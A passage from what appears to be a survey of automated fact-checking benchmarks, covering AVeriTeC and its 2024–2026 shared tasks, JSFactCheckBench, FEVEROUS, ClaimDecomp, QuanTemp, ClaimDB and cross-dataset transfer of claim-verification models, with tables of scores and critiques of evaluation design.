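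1. The first annotator extracts the main claim and adds missing context. In "we have 21 million unemployed", for instance, a reader needs to know who "we" are.
2. The second turns the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answers them from web pages, and gives a verdict. The article itself can't serve as evidence, but the documents it links to can. A search tool offers further pages from before the date of the claim.
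3. The third sees only the claim, questions and answers, and gives a verdict without reading the article.
4. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat steps 2 and 3. If these verdicts differ too, the claim is dropped.

About a quarter of the claims in the final dataset needed the second round. Dropping unresolved claims makes the labels more reliable but probably removes some of the hardest cases. The researchers also excluded predictions, opinions and claims that depend on images.

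Each claim has one of four labels. About 60% are refuted and a quarter are supported, with the rest split between "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

In one example, US congressman Morgan Griffith said in November 2020 that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The answers list total emissions of 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, and an estimated 3.4% rise in carbon dioxide emissions in 2018. The annotators chose "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". But "supported" would also have been a reasonable verdict, because even if total emissions had risen by 3.4% too, they would still have been about 9% below the 2007 level.

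A second group of annotators repeated the question-and-answer step for 100 claims, and their verdicts agreed with the first group's at a kappa of 0.619. This version of kappa treats all four labels as equally likely by chance, so the two groups gave the same verdict on about 71% of the claims. Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for how common each label is, was 0.503.

The date limit is approximate. Google estimates when a page appeared and is sometimes wrong. If annotators couldn't find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-checking article, which may be days later. About 6% of the answers in the development data come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the same claim.

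### Scoring evidence from the open web

FEVER's evaluation can test whether a system found the right Wikipedia sentence, but many web pages may contain the same fact. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore compared a system's questions and answers with the annotators' using METEOR, a measure of how closely the words of two texts match. The evidence score is

u = (1/n) × the highest total METEOR score from matching the two sets one to one

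where n is the number of question-answer pairs the annotators wrote. Suppose they wrote three, and the best matches among the system's pairs score 0.40, 0.30 and 0.11. The evidence score is 0.81/3, or 0.27. A correct verdict counts only if this score is at least 0.25, and the AVeriTeC score is the share of all claims that pass both tests.

When the researchers compared the two groups of annotators this way, the average evidence score was only 0.22, so typical human evidence would fail by this standard. Two useful answers can share few words. For example, one annotator might establish how much South Africans drink from the country's rank in Africa, and another from the average number of litres per person.

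Searching with good questions can turn up complete evidence for many more claims. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of searching for evidence on the same 20 claims. Searching for the claim alone, as in MultiFC, found complete evidence for 6. Adding questions written by a language model raised this to 9, and using the annotators' questions raised it to 16.

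Evidence improves verdicts on AVeriTeC. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o was right on 53.2% of the development claims without evidence, while InFact, a system built on the same model, was right on 72.4% with a collection of web pages for each claim. Always answering "refuted" would have been right on 61.0%.

### The shared tasks from 2024 to 2026

AVeriTeC became the basis of an annual competition, but the scores from different years are not comparable:

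| Year | Test claims | Main conditions | Winner | Winning score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,215 | Any model | TUDA_MAI | 63% | 11% |
| 2025 | 1,000 | Open models, one graphics card, one minute per claim | CTU AIC | 33% | 20% |
| 2026 | 352, all with images | Any model | HUMANE | 55% | 11% |

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provided a "knowledge store" of about 955 web documents per claim so that teams didn't have to pay for searches. The store included the pages annotators had used, as well as irrelevant pages meant to distract a system. This made the task somewhat easier than searching the open web, where the right page may never turn up.

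An error with date formats let later pages, including fact-checks of the claims themselves, into the store for some of the 1,215 newest claims. The organisers compared scores on these claims and the 1,000 older ones, and concluded that the error had no major effect on any group of teams. Judging by their figures, though, it seems to have helped systems that used the store. Among the systems with published descriptions, the 12 that used the store scored on average about 0.05 higher on the newer claims than on the older ones. The three that searched Google did about equally well on both sets, but three systems are too few to be sure that the error explains the difference.

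The 2024 evidence scores barely correlated with human ratings. One system's evidence contradicted the annotators' figures but scored well because the wording was similar. In 2025, Akhtar and colleagues instead had a language model split the annotators' evidence into single facts and count how many of them the system's evidence supported. This measure correlated at about 0.4 with human ratings of how much of the annotators' evidence a system had covered. A verdict counted only if more than half of the facts were supported.

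The lower winning score in 2025 therefore doesn't mean systems got worse. HerO came second in 2024 with 57%, and a smaller version of it, used as the 2025 baseline, scored 20% on new claims with the new measure. Systems in both years did badly on the two rarer labels. In 2025 none scored above 0.1 on either, and some never predicted them.

*The Automated Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 task, which uses claims that combine text and images. The organisers limited the evidence by date and excluded fact-checking sites, but a model can still draw on fact-checks in its training data. The winning team used Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data runs to January 2025, and only 22 of the test claims are more recent. The team scored 0.73 on those 22 claims and 0.53 on the others, so it gained no obvious advantage from fact-checks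 in the training data, but 22 claims are too few to rule one out.

The answers to older test sets are also increasingly likely to be in a model's training data. AVeriTeC splits its data by date partly to prevent this for models trained before the test period. But even the 2025 test claims end in December 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data runs later than that.

### Reference dates and approved sources

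JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark from October 2026, tests whether systems can fact-check language models' answers. Its paper, *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, argues that a score depends on three design decisions: which claims to check, under what conditions to judge them, and which sources to accept as evidence.

For the first decision, the researchers took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Language models answered each question twice, and a program split the answers into 1,913 claims. One false claim was "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee".

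The second decision includes a reference time for each label, which none of the 14 earlier datasets in the paper's comparison has. AVeriTeC records the date somebody made the claim and uses it to limit the evidence available to annotators. For a politician's statement the difference is small, since fact-checkers normally judge a statement as of the day it was made. But a sentence from a language model's answer has no comparable date, and 46% of the 85 questions have answers that can change, such as whether an app exists for a certain device.

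The researchers also labelled claims by their importance to the question. All six models they tested were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, although the gap was statistically significant for only three models.

For the third decision, they drew up a list of 1,397 approved web domains, made up of government, university, company and news sites, and sites that Japanese Wikipedia often cites. They excluded two fact-checking sites to reduce leaked verdicts, but some may remain because newspapers and government agencies also correct rumours.

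Three professional annotators judged each claim using up to ten pages that a program had already found. Their combined time was nine minutes per claim, at a cost of about $7.50. A journalist may need a day or more to check a claim, but also has to find the evidence and often deals with more complicated claims.

The researchers gave the models different amounts of evidence for the same claims. These are the macro F1 scores without the reference time:

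| Model | No evidence | Quoted passage | Page with the passage | Up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |

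When given only the passage that annotators had quoted, the models scored within 0.08 of each other. When given up to ten pages, the gap between the best and worst grew to 0.25, because the smaller models had trouble picking out the relevant page. A dataset that supplies only the deciding passage would not show this difference. Even the ten-page test is easier than a real search, since the extract from the cited page always includes the passage.

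The scores for quoted passages may be too high. Annotators recorded no passage for the 559 claims they labelled NEI, and the paper doesn't explain what the models received for those claims. If the evidence field was empty, it revealed the label.

Giving the models the reference time changed their scores by at most 0.063, and the effect was significant for only three of the six. Showing them the question and the full answer that the claim came from had a much larger effect on the four smaller models. When the evidence was the quoted passage, adding this context raised the share of claims that LLM-jp-4 labelled "supported" from 54% to 93%. The model seems to have treated the surrounding answer as evidence for the claim, despite instructions not to.

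### The case for using published fact-checks

People can check a rumour by searching for a fact-check, and a system that helps them should do the same. False claims often circulate long after somebody has refuted them, so a test that bars published fact-checks understates how well a system would handle such claims in practice. Glockner and colleagues call existing fact-checks highly valuable and say that automatic methods should use them, but they object to treating success with those articles as evidence that a system can refute new misinformation.

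Banning published fact-checks as evidence understates a system's performance more when claims repeat often. In the seven speeches and interviews that Shaar and colleagues examined, earlier PolitiFact verdicts could settle only 18% of the sentences possibly worth checking. The share is probably higher for viral rumours, which people copy word for word. A single score can't represent both situations, so a system needs separate tests for claims that have a published fact-check and claims that don't yet have one.

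For new claims, a date limit is more realistic than a ban on fact-checking sites. Suppose a fact-checking organisation refutes a rumour in March and a politician repeats it in May. A journalist checking the politician's claim can read the March article, and AVeriTeC's rules allow a system to read it too. The AVerImaTeC organisers' ban would remove the article from the evidence they provide.

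## What reasoning and world knowledge each kind of claim needs

Besides finding the right documents, a checker has to work out what a claim means, which figure would settle it, and sometimes how a law or an institution works. The amount of this extra work varies with the source of the claim.

### Five claims, step by step

The political example, from MultiFC, is Donald Trump's October 2018 claim that cars assembled in Mexico and Canada from foreign parts enter the United States untaxed. FactCheck.org rated it "distorts". A checker has to know that "untaxed" means free of import tariffs and that NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, set the rules at the time. NAFTA let cars cross the border without a tariff only if at least 62.5% of a car's cost came from North America, so parts from Germany or Japan could make up some of an untaxed car but not most of it. The checker then has to decide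 whether leaving out this limit makes the claim misleading.

A Facebook post from 31 January 2021 claimed that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had bought $1.25 million of Tesla shares the day before Joe Biden ordered the government's whole fleet to go electric. Checking this claim requires the dates and amounts of the trades and the text of the order. Members of Congress report trades in broad ranges of value and include their spouses' trades, so the forms need some interpretation. In the order, Biden told officials to draw up a plan for clean and zero-emission vehicles.

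In *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) use the example of a post about Pelosi that implies its main accusation, insider trading, without stating it. PolitiFact found that Pelosi had reported Tesla transactions, but that the post misrepresented both the purchases and Biden's policies to suggest improper trading.

The debate example is Trump's "I did not", his reply in 2016 when Hillary Clinton said he thinks climate change is a Chinese hoax. Checking it requires no statistics, but the checker has to know what Trump was denying and find what he had said before. In 2012 he tweeted that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. The tweet doesn't contain the word "hoax", so the checker has to judge whether it means the same thing. The checker also has to decide whether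 to accept Trump's later explanation that the tweet was a joke. One clear earlier statement can refute a denial like this, but no search can fully confirm it.

The Wikipedia example comes from *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built from Wikipedia's text and tables. The claim is that Nimbapur, in India's second-most populous state, had 1,903 residents in the 2011 census, nearly half of them non-workers. The claim gives the place, year and source. A checker reads the numbers of residents and non-workers from a table, divides the second by the first, and looks up the state's population rank. If the table listed 930 non-workers, the share would be 49%.

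The scientific example, from SciFact, is the claim that the 1000 Genomes Project makes it possible to map rare genetic variants with larger penetrance effects than common variants. Penetrance is the share of people with a variant who show the associated trait. One abstract is enough to assign SciFact's label, "supports", but a geneticist judging whether the claim is true would have to weigh several studies by their size and methods.

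Checking scientific claims on social media often also requires finding the study in question, because people mention studies without linking to them. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* gives the example "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work". One of the competition's tasks is to pick out the paper that such a post mentions from a pool of candidates.

| Claim | Who and when | Figure or comparison | Sources to combine | Background knowledge | Final judgment |
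|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untaxed cars (speech) | Trump in 2018, under NAFTA | North American share of a car's cost | Treaty and tariff rules | How trade agreements define a local product | Does leaving out the limit mislead? |
| Pelosi and Tesla (rumour) | Dates of the trades and the order | Value of the trades | Disclosure forms and Biden's order | How lawmakers report trades, and what insider trading is | Do the facts support the unstated accusation? |
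| "I did not" (debate) | Trump, answering Clinton | None | Debate transcript and earlier statements | Trump's record on climate | Does the tweet amount to what he denied? |
| Nimbapur (Wikipedia) | Stated in the claim | Non-workers divided by residents | A table and the state's rank | Almost none | Is the share "nearly half"? |
| Rare variants (science) | Named project, unnamed study | Rare against common variants | One abstract for the label, several studies for the truth | Genetics | Does the abstract imply the claim? |

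These examples don't represent every claim from their sources. A political claim can also be simple. Chen and colleagues cite one about the number of undocumented Canadians in the United States, which depends on a single statistic.

### Counting the pieces of evidence

In *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*, Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020) measured how often political claims need several linked pieces of evidence. For their dataset, PolitiHop, annotators read PolitiFact's articles on 500 claims and marked sets of sentences sufficient to justify each verdict. A single sentence was enough for 24.8% of the claims, compared with 83.2% in FEVER. The sets in the test data contained 2.9 sentences on average.

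The two percentages measure slightly different things. PolitiHop's sentences come from a journalist's finished argument, so a claim looks more complex if the journalist spreads one point over two sentences. The annotators also agreed less on which sentences to mark (an alpha of 0.44) than on the verdict (0.64). Still, the gap between 25% and 83% is probably too large for writing style to explain.

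Models did poorly on PolitiHop even though they received the whole article. BERT, trained on the dataset, gave the right verdict for 76% of test claims, while always answering "false" would have been right for about 75%. It both found a complete set of evidence and gave the right verdict for only 24.5% of claims. A model designed to pass information between sentences did both for 23.5%.

FEVEROUS has more varied evidence than FEVER, and its claims average 25 words instead of 9. Annotators who checked its 87,026 claims recorded the main challenge of each:

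| Main challenge | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from several pages or sections | 14,100 | 16% |
| Combining tables and text | 12,058 | 14% |
| Numerical reasoning | 8,827 | 10% |
| Telling apart things with the same name | 1,754 | 2% |
| Search terms that aren't in the claim | 1,148 | 1% |
| Other | 49,139 | 56% |

These shares understate how often each kind of reasoning occurs, because annotators could choose only one challenge per claim. For example, 27% of the evidence sets contain both sentences and table cells, about twice the share of claims for which combining them was the main challenge. The Nimbapur claim counts only as numerical, although it also includes a fact about the state.

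Finding search terms is rarely the main difficulty in FEVEROUS. For about 84% of the claims, the evidence pages match a word or phrase in the claim. The PolitiFact claim about sharks and vaccines was harder to search for, because a checker had to think of "squalene" as a search term.

Claim writers also had to avoid subjective statements, vague words such as "rarely" and "many", and contemporary political topics, which removed much of the interpretation that political claims require. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that FEVEROUS does not account for cherry-picking. Cherry-picking is a common problem in politicians' claims, so the 10%, 16% and 14% can't be used as estimates for those claims.

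Annotators used some judgment in FEVEROUS. They could refute a claim if it would mislead them given the evidence, even if Wikipedia didn't explicitly rule it out. "Shakira is Canadian" is refuted under this rule, but it is NEI under FEVER's stricter one.

### Questions that the claim doesn't mention

Chen and colleagues studied the unstated parts of political claims directly. For their dataset, ClaimDecomp, annotators read PolitiFact's summary of its reasoning on each of 1,200 claims and wrote the yes-or-no questions that the summary answered. The researchers removed claims with three or fewer verbs, so their results apply only to complex claims.

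On average, a claim had 2.15 literal questions, which a reader could ask from its wording alone, and 1.02 implied questions, which took further knowledge. The researchers sorted the implied questions by the knowledge needed to ask them:

| Knowledge needed | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | 38.8% | Did Barack Obama's election cause the stock market to crash? |
| Background to the claim | 37.6% | Does voting by mail carry a greater risk of fraud? |
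| What the speaker is implying | 16.5% | Were Pelosi's stock purchases insider trading? |
| Care with statistics | 7.1% | Does the United States have the highest rate of gun deaths, or only the highest number? |

Chen and colleagues then trained T5, a language model, to write the questions from the claim and its speaker, date and venue. In a test on 50 claims, it produced 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When it also received PolitiFact's summary, it produced 95% of the literal questions and 50% of the implied ones. Current language models are much stronger than T5, so they would probably produce more than 18% of the implied questions without the summary.

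The results also suggest that a checker needs good questions to find the evidence, but often needs some evidence to think of the questions. Chen and colleagues propose searching for background first, writing questions from it, and then searching again.

The questions helped to find evidence. In one test, a program had to pick out the relevant paragraphs of a PolitiFact article. Its F1 was 0.37 when it used the claim, 0.45 with T5's questions and 0.60 with the annotators' questions, compared with 0.69 for people. This was much easier than searching the web because the program was given the right article.

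Answering every question correctly doesn't always determine the verdict. Chen and colleagues tried calculating a rating from the share of "yes" answers, using six equal intervals for PolitiFact's six ratings. One claim compared how the stock market reacted to the elections of Trump, Obama and George W. Bush. Two of its four questions had "yes" answers, and a share of 0.5 corresponds to "half true". PolitiFact had rated the claim "mostly false" because some questions mattered more than others.

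On the 50 claims, this method had a macro F1 of 0.30, or 0.46 after a researcher removed irrelevant questions, compared with 0.16 for random answers. A system also has to identify which part of a claim matters most, which in the Pelosi post is the unstated accusation.

### Numbers and dates

Numbers are common in political claims. *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) reports numerical quantities in 36% of ClaimBuster's check-worthy debate sentences. The 10% figure for FEVEROUS is not comparable because it counts only claims where the numbers were the main challenge.

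QuanTemp contains 15,514 claims about quantities or dates, collected from 45 fact-checking organisations. A program selected claims with more than one numerical expression, and this method was 95% accurate in a manual check of 1,000 claims. About 58% of the claims are false, 19% are true, and 23% are labelled "conflicting".

One of the false claims was that, under a Republican tax plan, American families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. The evidence gives the same figure, but only for the 8 million households earning up to $86,100 whose taxes would rise. They make up only 6.5% of the nearly 122 million households in the bottom three fifths of incomes. A program that just matched the $794 figures would wrongly label the claim as supported. As with Shailesh Vara's average for barristers, the problem is which people the figure covers.

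The best system that V and colleagues tested had a macro F1 of 0.58. Models already trained on numerical text did up to 12% better than general ones. The researchers removed search results from more than 150 fact-checking websites, so the systems had less opportunity to copy a published verdict than those tested on MultiFC. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) introduced a successor, QuanTemp++, which identifies the relevant evidence for each claim.

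The 2026 CheckThat! competition used QuanTemp's English claims plus 3,260 Arabic and 2,808 Spanish claims. For each training claim, GPT-4o mini generated 20 explanations, each leading to a verdict. Teams use these to train a model that ranks explanations for new claims and bases its verdict on the highest-ranked ones. The organisers score both the verdicts and how many of the good explanations appear in the top five.

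The task counts an explanation as good if it leads to the correct verdict, even if its steps are unsound. An explanation that labeled the tax claim false because $794 was misread as $749 would still count as good. This makes the task a weak test of reasoning, since it rewards models for predicting which explanations reach the correct verdict.

### Matching text or reasoning about it

*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines how much reasoning existing tests require. It uses LLMAggreFact, a benchmark that combines nine datasets in which a system decides whether a given document supports a given claim.

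GPT-4o mini wrote a step-by-step explanation and an answer for each of 30,400 document-claim pairs. Rao and Callison-Burch kept the 24,100 explanations whose answer matched the recorded label. They read a sample of 1,000, drawn from all nine datasets, and found six kinds of reasoning:

| Reasoning | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct matching | The claim appears word for word in the document |
| Implication | A reviewer's praise for the shrimp implies that it is fresh |
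| Noticing missing evidence | A document about a star's temperature never mentions its mass |
| Combining several points | Several bad reviews together show that a restaurant's food is poor |
| Noticing a difference in scope | The document covers conservation of energy, but the claim adds conservation of mass |
| Checking step by step | Each ingredient in a recipe instruction appears in the document |

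Direct matching was by far the most common kind, but the datasets differed greatly in the others. About half of the explanations for AggreFact-CNN, which contains news summaries, combined several points. Missing evidence came up in under 1% of the explanations for AggreFact-CNN but over 70% of those for FactCheck-GPT. Step-by-step checking did not exceed about 0.9% in any dataset. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that high scores mainly reflect an ability to find and match the relevant text.

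They also trained a small language model, ClaimTrace, on the explanations and studied its mistakes on three kinds of claims:

| Claims | Most common mistakes |
|---|---|
| General (LLMAggreFact) | Accepting a claim because it shares words with the document (5.3% of all examples); failing to combine sentences (4.6% of all examples) |
| Scientific (SciFact) | Demanding explicit evidence for every detail (41.4% of errors); confusing negation or time (32.8% of errors) |
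| Mathematical (based on school word problems) | Arithmetic (43.2% of errors); demanding explicit evidence (25.0% of errors); failing to combine sentences (22.7% of errors) |

The percentages for general claims are shares of all examples, while the others are shares of errors, so only the order of the mistakes within each row is meaningful. In one of the scientific errors, ClaimTrace rejected the claim about rare genetic variants because the abstract didn't mention the number of genomes.

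The method probably overestimates how common direct matching is. Dropping explanations with the wrong answer removed 21% of the pairs. Some of those may have had faulty labels, but others were probably too hard for GPT-4o mini. If none of the removed pairs could be settled by direct matching, its true share would be about a fifth lower than the reported share.

The exact share is also unclear. The paper reports 27,988 cases of direct matching, more than the 24,100 explanations it analysed. Some explanations may have counted more than once, but the paper doesn't state this or explain how the researchers classified the explanations outside their sample of 1,000.

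A model's written explanation may also differ from how it reached its answer. In the paper's opening example, a document gives the boiling point of water as 212°F, and the claim gives 100°C. ClaimTrace correctly accepts the claim, while MiniCheck, a larger model, rejects it. However, ClaimTrace's explanation includes the false statement that 100°C equals 100°F before giving the correct conversion. Rao and Callison-Burch also acknowledge that a model other than GPT-4o mini might tend to use different kinds of reasoning, and that a model larger than ClaimTrace might make different mistakes.

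The study's main limit is that none of its nine datasets contains PolitiFact claims or debate sentences, and every claim comes with a document to check it against. The study is good evidence that many tests of this kind reward text matching, but it can't show that the same is true of political claims, and PolitiHop suggests that it isn't.

### What a model knows without searching

A language model may already know enough to judge a claim. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, tested this on nine datasets. They measured results with ROC-AUC, the probability that a system rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect system scores 100. These are the results for five of the datasets:

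| Claims | GPT-4.1 from memory | Llama 3.1 8B from memory | Llama 3.1 8B with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 99.5 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| Companies | 92.3 | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| PopQA (facts of varying popularity) | 84.7 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| AVeriTeC | 76.7 | 62.9 | 74.4 |
| X-Fact | 62.8 | 51.9 | 73.3 |

Both models were almost perfect on statements that a program had generated from templates, such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". They did much worse on claims from fact-checkers, and search helped Llama only on those claims. The researchers had already removed claims that depended on missing context, including 17% of AVeriTeC's and 51% of X-Fact's, so missing context can't be the main reason for the gap.

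X-Fact is difficult partly because none of its claims are in English. The smaller models refused to judge non-English claims in up to 58% of cases. The measured benefit of search may be overstated, since the paper mentions no filter to keep published fact-checks out of the search results.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also developed INTRA, which uses the values a model computes internally as it reads a claim. Simple classifiers use the values from each of the model's middle layers to estimate whether the claim is true, and a formula combines their estimates. With Llama, INTRA averaged 77.7 over the nine datasets, the same score as with search, and took about 0.06 seconds per claim instead of 0.95.

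The scores behind that average vary widely by source. INTRA scored 66.7 on AVeriTeC and 57.1 on X-Fact, well below the scores with search. Its 89.3 on PopQA, after training on other claims from the same dataset, helped offset these low scores. INTRA is therefore a fast way to check common facts, but not a substitute for search for claims from a fact-checker's archive.

Models are especially unlikely to remember exact statistics. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write claims from 434 statistical tables published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). When they hid the claims' figures and asked Qwen3 to fill them in, it gave the exact figure only 2% of the time. An approximate figure would sometimes be enough to reject a false claim,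 but not to detect a small change in a number.

A model can also recall a fact from the wrong period. NAFTA required 62.5% of a car's cost to come from North America, while its successor requires 75%. A model that applied the newer rule to Trump's 2018 claim would use the wrong threshold, even if it recalled that rule accurately.

### Claims that need a database

Some claims summarise too many records for anyone to check by reading. In August 2025, Trump said that Washington, D.C., had 41 homicides per 100,000 people, the highest rate "anywhere in the world". *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the city's police publish the crime records in one large file.

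Besides the file, a checker needs the city's population and comparable figures for other cities, and has to decide which year the claim refers to. Washington had 274 homicides in 2023 and 187 in 2024, so a rate near 41 per 100,000 people fits 2023 much better.

Theologitis and colleagues built ClaimDB to test the calculation step. They started with questions about 80 real databases, and experts had already written a query to answer each question. They kept queries such as those that sorted records, calculated averages or combined at least three tables, and ran them to get the answers. GPT-5 then wrote true, false and unanswerable claims from each answer, and models from three other companies filtered out about 14% of the claims.

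The dataset has 53,368 claims. A typical claim comes with a database of 11 tables and 4.6 million records, which is about 50 to 100 times more text than the largest models can process at once. One claim lists the five Californian cities with the lowest school enrolment. To check it, a system has to write a query that adds up or sorts the enrolment figures.

GPT-5 mini was the most accurate of 30 models, at 82.7%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 80.9% and Gemini 3 Flash at 80.1%. More than half of the models scored below 55%. Without access to the database, GPT-5 mini scored 36.7%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. These are small, cheap models, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. GPT-5 mini may also have had a slight advantage because a related model wrote the claims.

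About 93% of queries from GPT-5 mini and 99% from Claude Haiku 4.5, the best models, ran successfully, so most of their mistakes came from requesting the wrong data or misinterpreting the results.

The models also had trouble recognising when a database could not settle a claim. GPT-5 mini identified 78% of the "not enough information" (NEI) claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 identified 68%. One such claim was that most families in a Californian town homeschool their children, but the database has no information on homeschooling. Qwen3 had the opposite problem, answering NEI for about half of the claims the database could settle.

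ClaimDB's claims usually specify what to calculate, and the system always receives the right database. Someone checking a politician's claim has to work out both what to calculate and which data to use. Devasier and colleagues tested part of this by making a system choose among the 434 OECD tables, which average nearly 600,000 rows each. The system's main weakness was finding the right table or the right data within it, so it often answered NEI.

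## Whether systems built on one domain work on another

Checking a politician's statistic takes different evidence and reasoning from checking a sentence altered from Wikipedia, so a system trained on one kind of claim may fail on the other. Researchers test this by training a system on one dataset and scoring it on another, or by running the same system on several datasets. Scores usually fall, often by a lot. It is harder to establish why, because datasets whose claims come from different sources almost always differ in other ways too.

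### Eleven datasets and one model

Pan and colleagues ran a broad early test in 2023 using eight existing datasets. They used three of these in two versions, one with short evidence and one with longer passages, for a total of 11 datasets. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on each dataset separately and tested it on the others. The model always received the evidence along with the claim, so it didn't have to search for it.

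These are the macro F1 scores for five of the datasets, with the score on a model's own dataset in bold:

| Trained on | FEVER | VitaminC | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | **0.89** | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| VitaminC | 0.65 | **0.87** | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.24 | 0.20 | **0.63** | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SciFact | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | **0.54** | 0.04 |
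| PubHealth | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.42 | **0.72** |

Pan and colleagues compared each model tested on a new dataset with one trained on that dataset. Models trained on artificial claims scored 37% lower on natural claims. Models trained on natural claims scored 56% lower on natural claims from other datasets and 72% lower on artificial ones. On FEVER, the models trained on Climate-FEVER and SciFact scored below the 0.33 or so expected from random guessing, presumably because they gave one label too often.

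PubHealth strongly affects these averages. Without it, the drop from artificial to natural claims would be about 24%. On SciFact, the model trained on FEVER even beat the one trained on SciFact itself, which had only 868 training claims compared with FEVER's 145,327.

### How much was due to size

To control for dataset size, Pan and colleagues repeated the test with 800 training examples from each dataset. Models trained on natural claims then did slightly better on other natural claims than models trained on artificial claims did. The researchers conclude that much of FEVER's advantage came from its size.

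The scores suggest that several of the models had learned almost nothing. The one trained on 800 FEVER claims scored 0.17 on FEVER, the same as always giving one answer. On PubHealth, where 60% of claims are supported, always answering "supported" gives an F1 of 0.75 for that label and 0 for the other two, which averages to a macro F1 of 0.25. The models trained on FEVER and VitaminC both scored 0.25 there. The control therefore shows that 800 examples were too few for this model, but not which kind of claim transfers better when the training sets are the same size.

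A second experiment offers a better comparison. Pan and colleagues left out NEI claims and tested all 11 datasets with two labels. These included FoolMeTwice, for which players in a game wrote claims from Wikipedia. Three of the training sets were of roughly similar size:

| Trained on | Kind of claim | Training claims | Average evidence length | F1 on Climate-FEVER | F1 on SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
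| FoolMeTwice | Artificial | About 10,400 | 37 tokens | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| PubHealth | Natural | About 8,000 | 138 tokens | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| FAVIQ | Natural, by Pan's definition | About 17,000 | 305 tokens | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| FEVER | Artificial | About 107,000 | 36 tokens | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Models trained on FoolMeTwice did nearly as well as those trained on FEVER, with a tenth of the training claims, and much better than those trained on either set of natural claims, so size isn't the whole explanation. One possibility is that FoolMeTwice's claims share fewer words with their evidence than most artificial claims do, which makes word matching less useful in training. Another is that short evidence is easier to learn from.

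Pan and colleagues' results with FEVER directly support the second explanation. Their three-label model scored 0.56 on SciFact with short evidence and 0.28 with whole Wikipedia paragraphs. Both versions used the same claims and labels, so a change in where the claims came from cannot explain the drop.

Scores also depended on which labels were used. Removing the NEI label raised the FEVER model's score from 0.56 to 0.87 on SciFact and from 0.22 to 0.58 on PubHealth. Choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among three, but these gains are larger than random guessing would gain from the change. Transferred models did worst on refuted claims, which they often confused with NEI.

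A little training on the target dataset recovered much of the lost performance. Training the FEVER model on 150 SciFact examples raised its score there from 0.56 to 0.76. Pan and colleagues also trained a program on FEVER to generate a claim from a given passage and label, then used it to generate claims from PubHealth's evidence. A model trained on those claims scored 0.70 on PubHealth, even though about 30% of the claims didn't match their intended labels. Since the program had learned how claims relate to labels from FEVER alone, the original failure on PubHealth probably had little to do with missing medical knowledge.

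### The same systems on four datasets

In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues tested nine models on AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateCheck and Climate-FEVER. Their test included the search for evidence, which Pan's did not. Two of the systems, AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, had come first and second in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. The logistic regression and Longformer models read only the claims, and the researchers trained them afresh on each dataset. These are some of the macro F1 scores:

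| System | Receives evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | No | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Logistic regression on the claim's words | No | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Longformer | No | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with search results | Yes | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
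| AIC CTU | Yes | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| SANCTUARY | Yes | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

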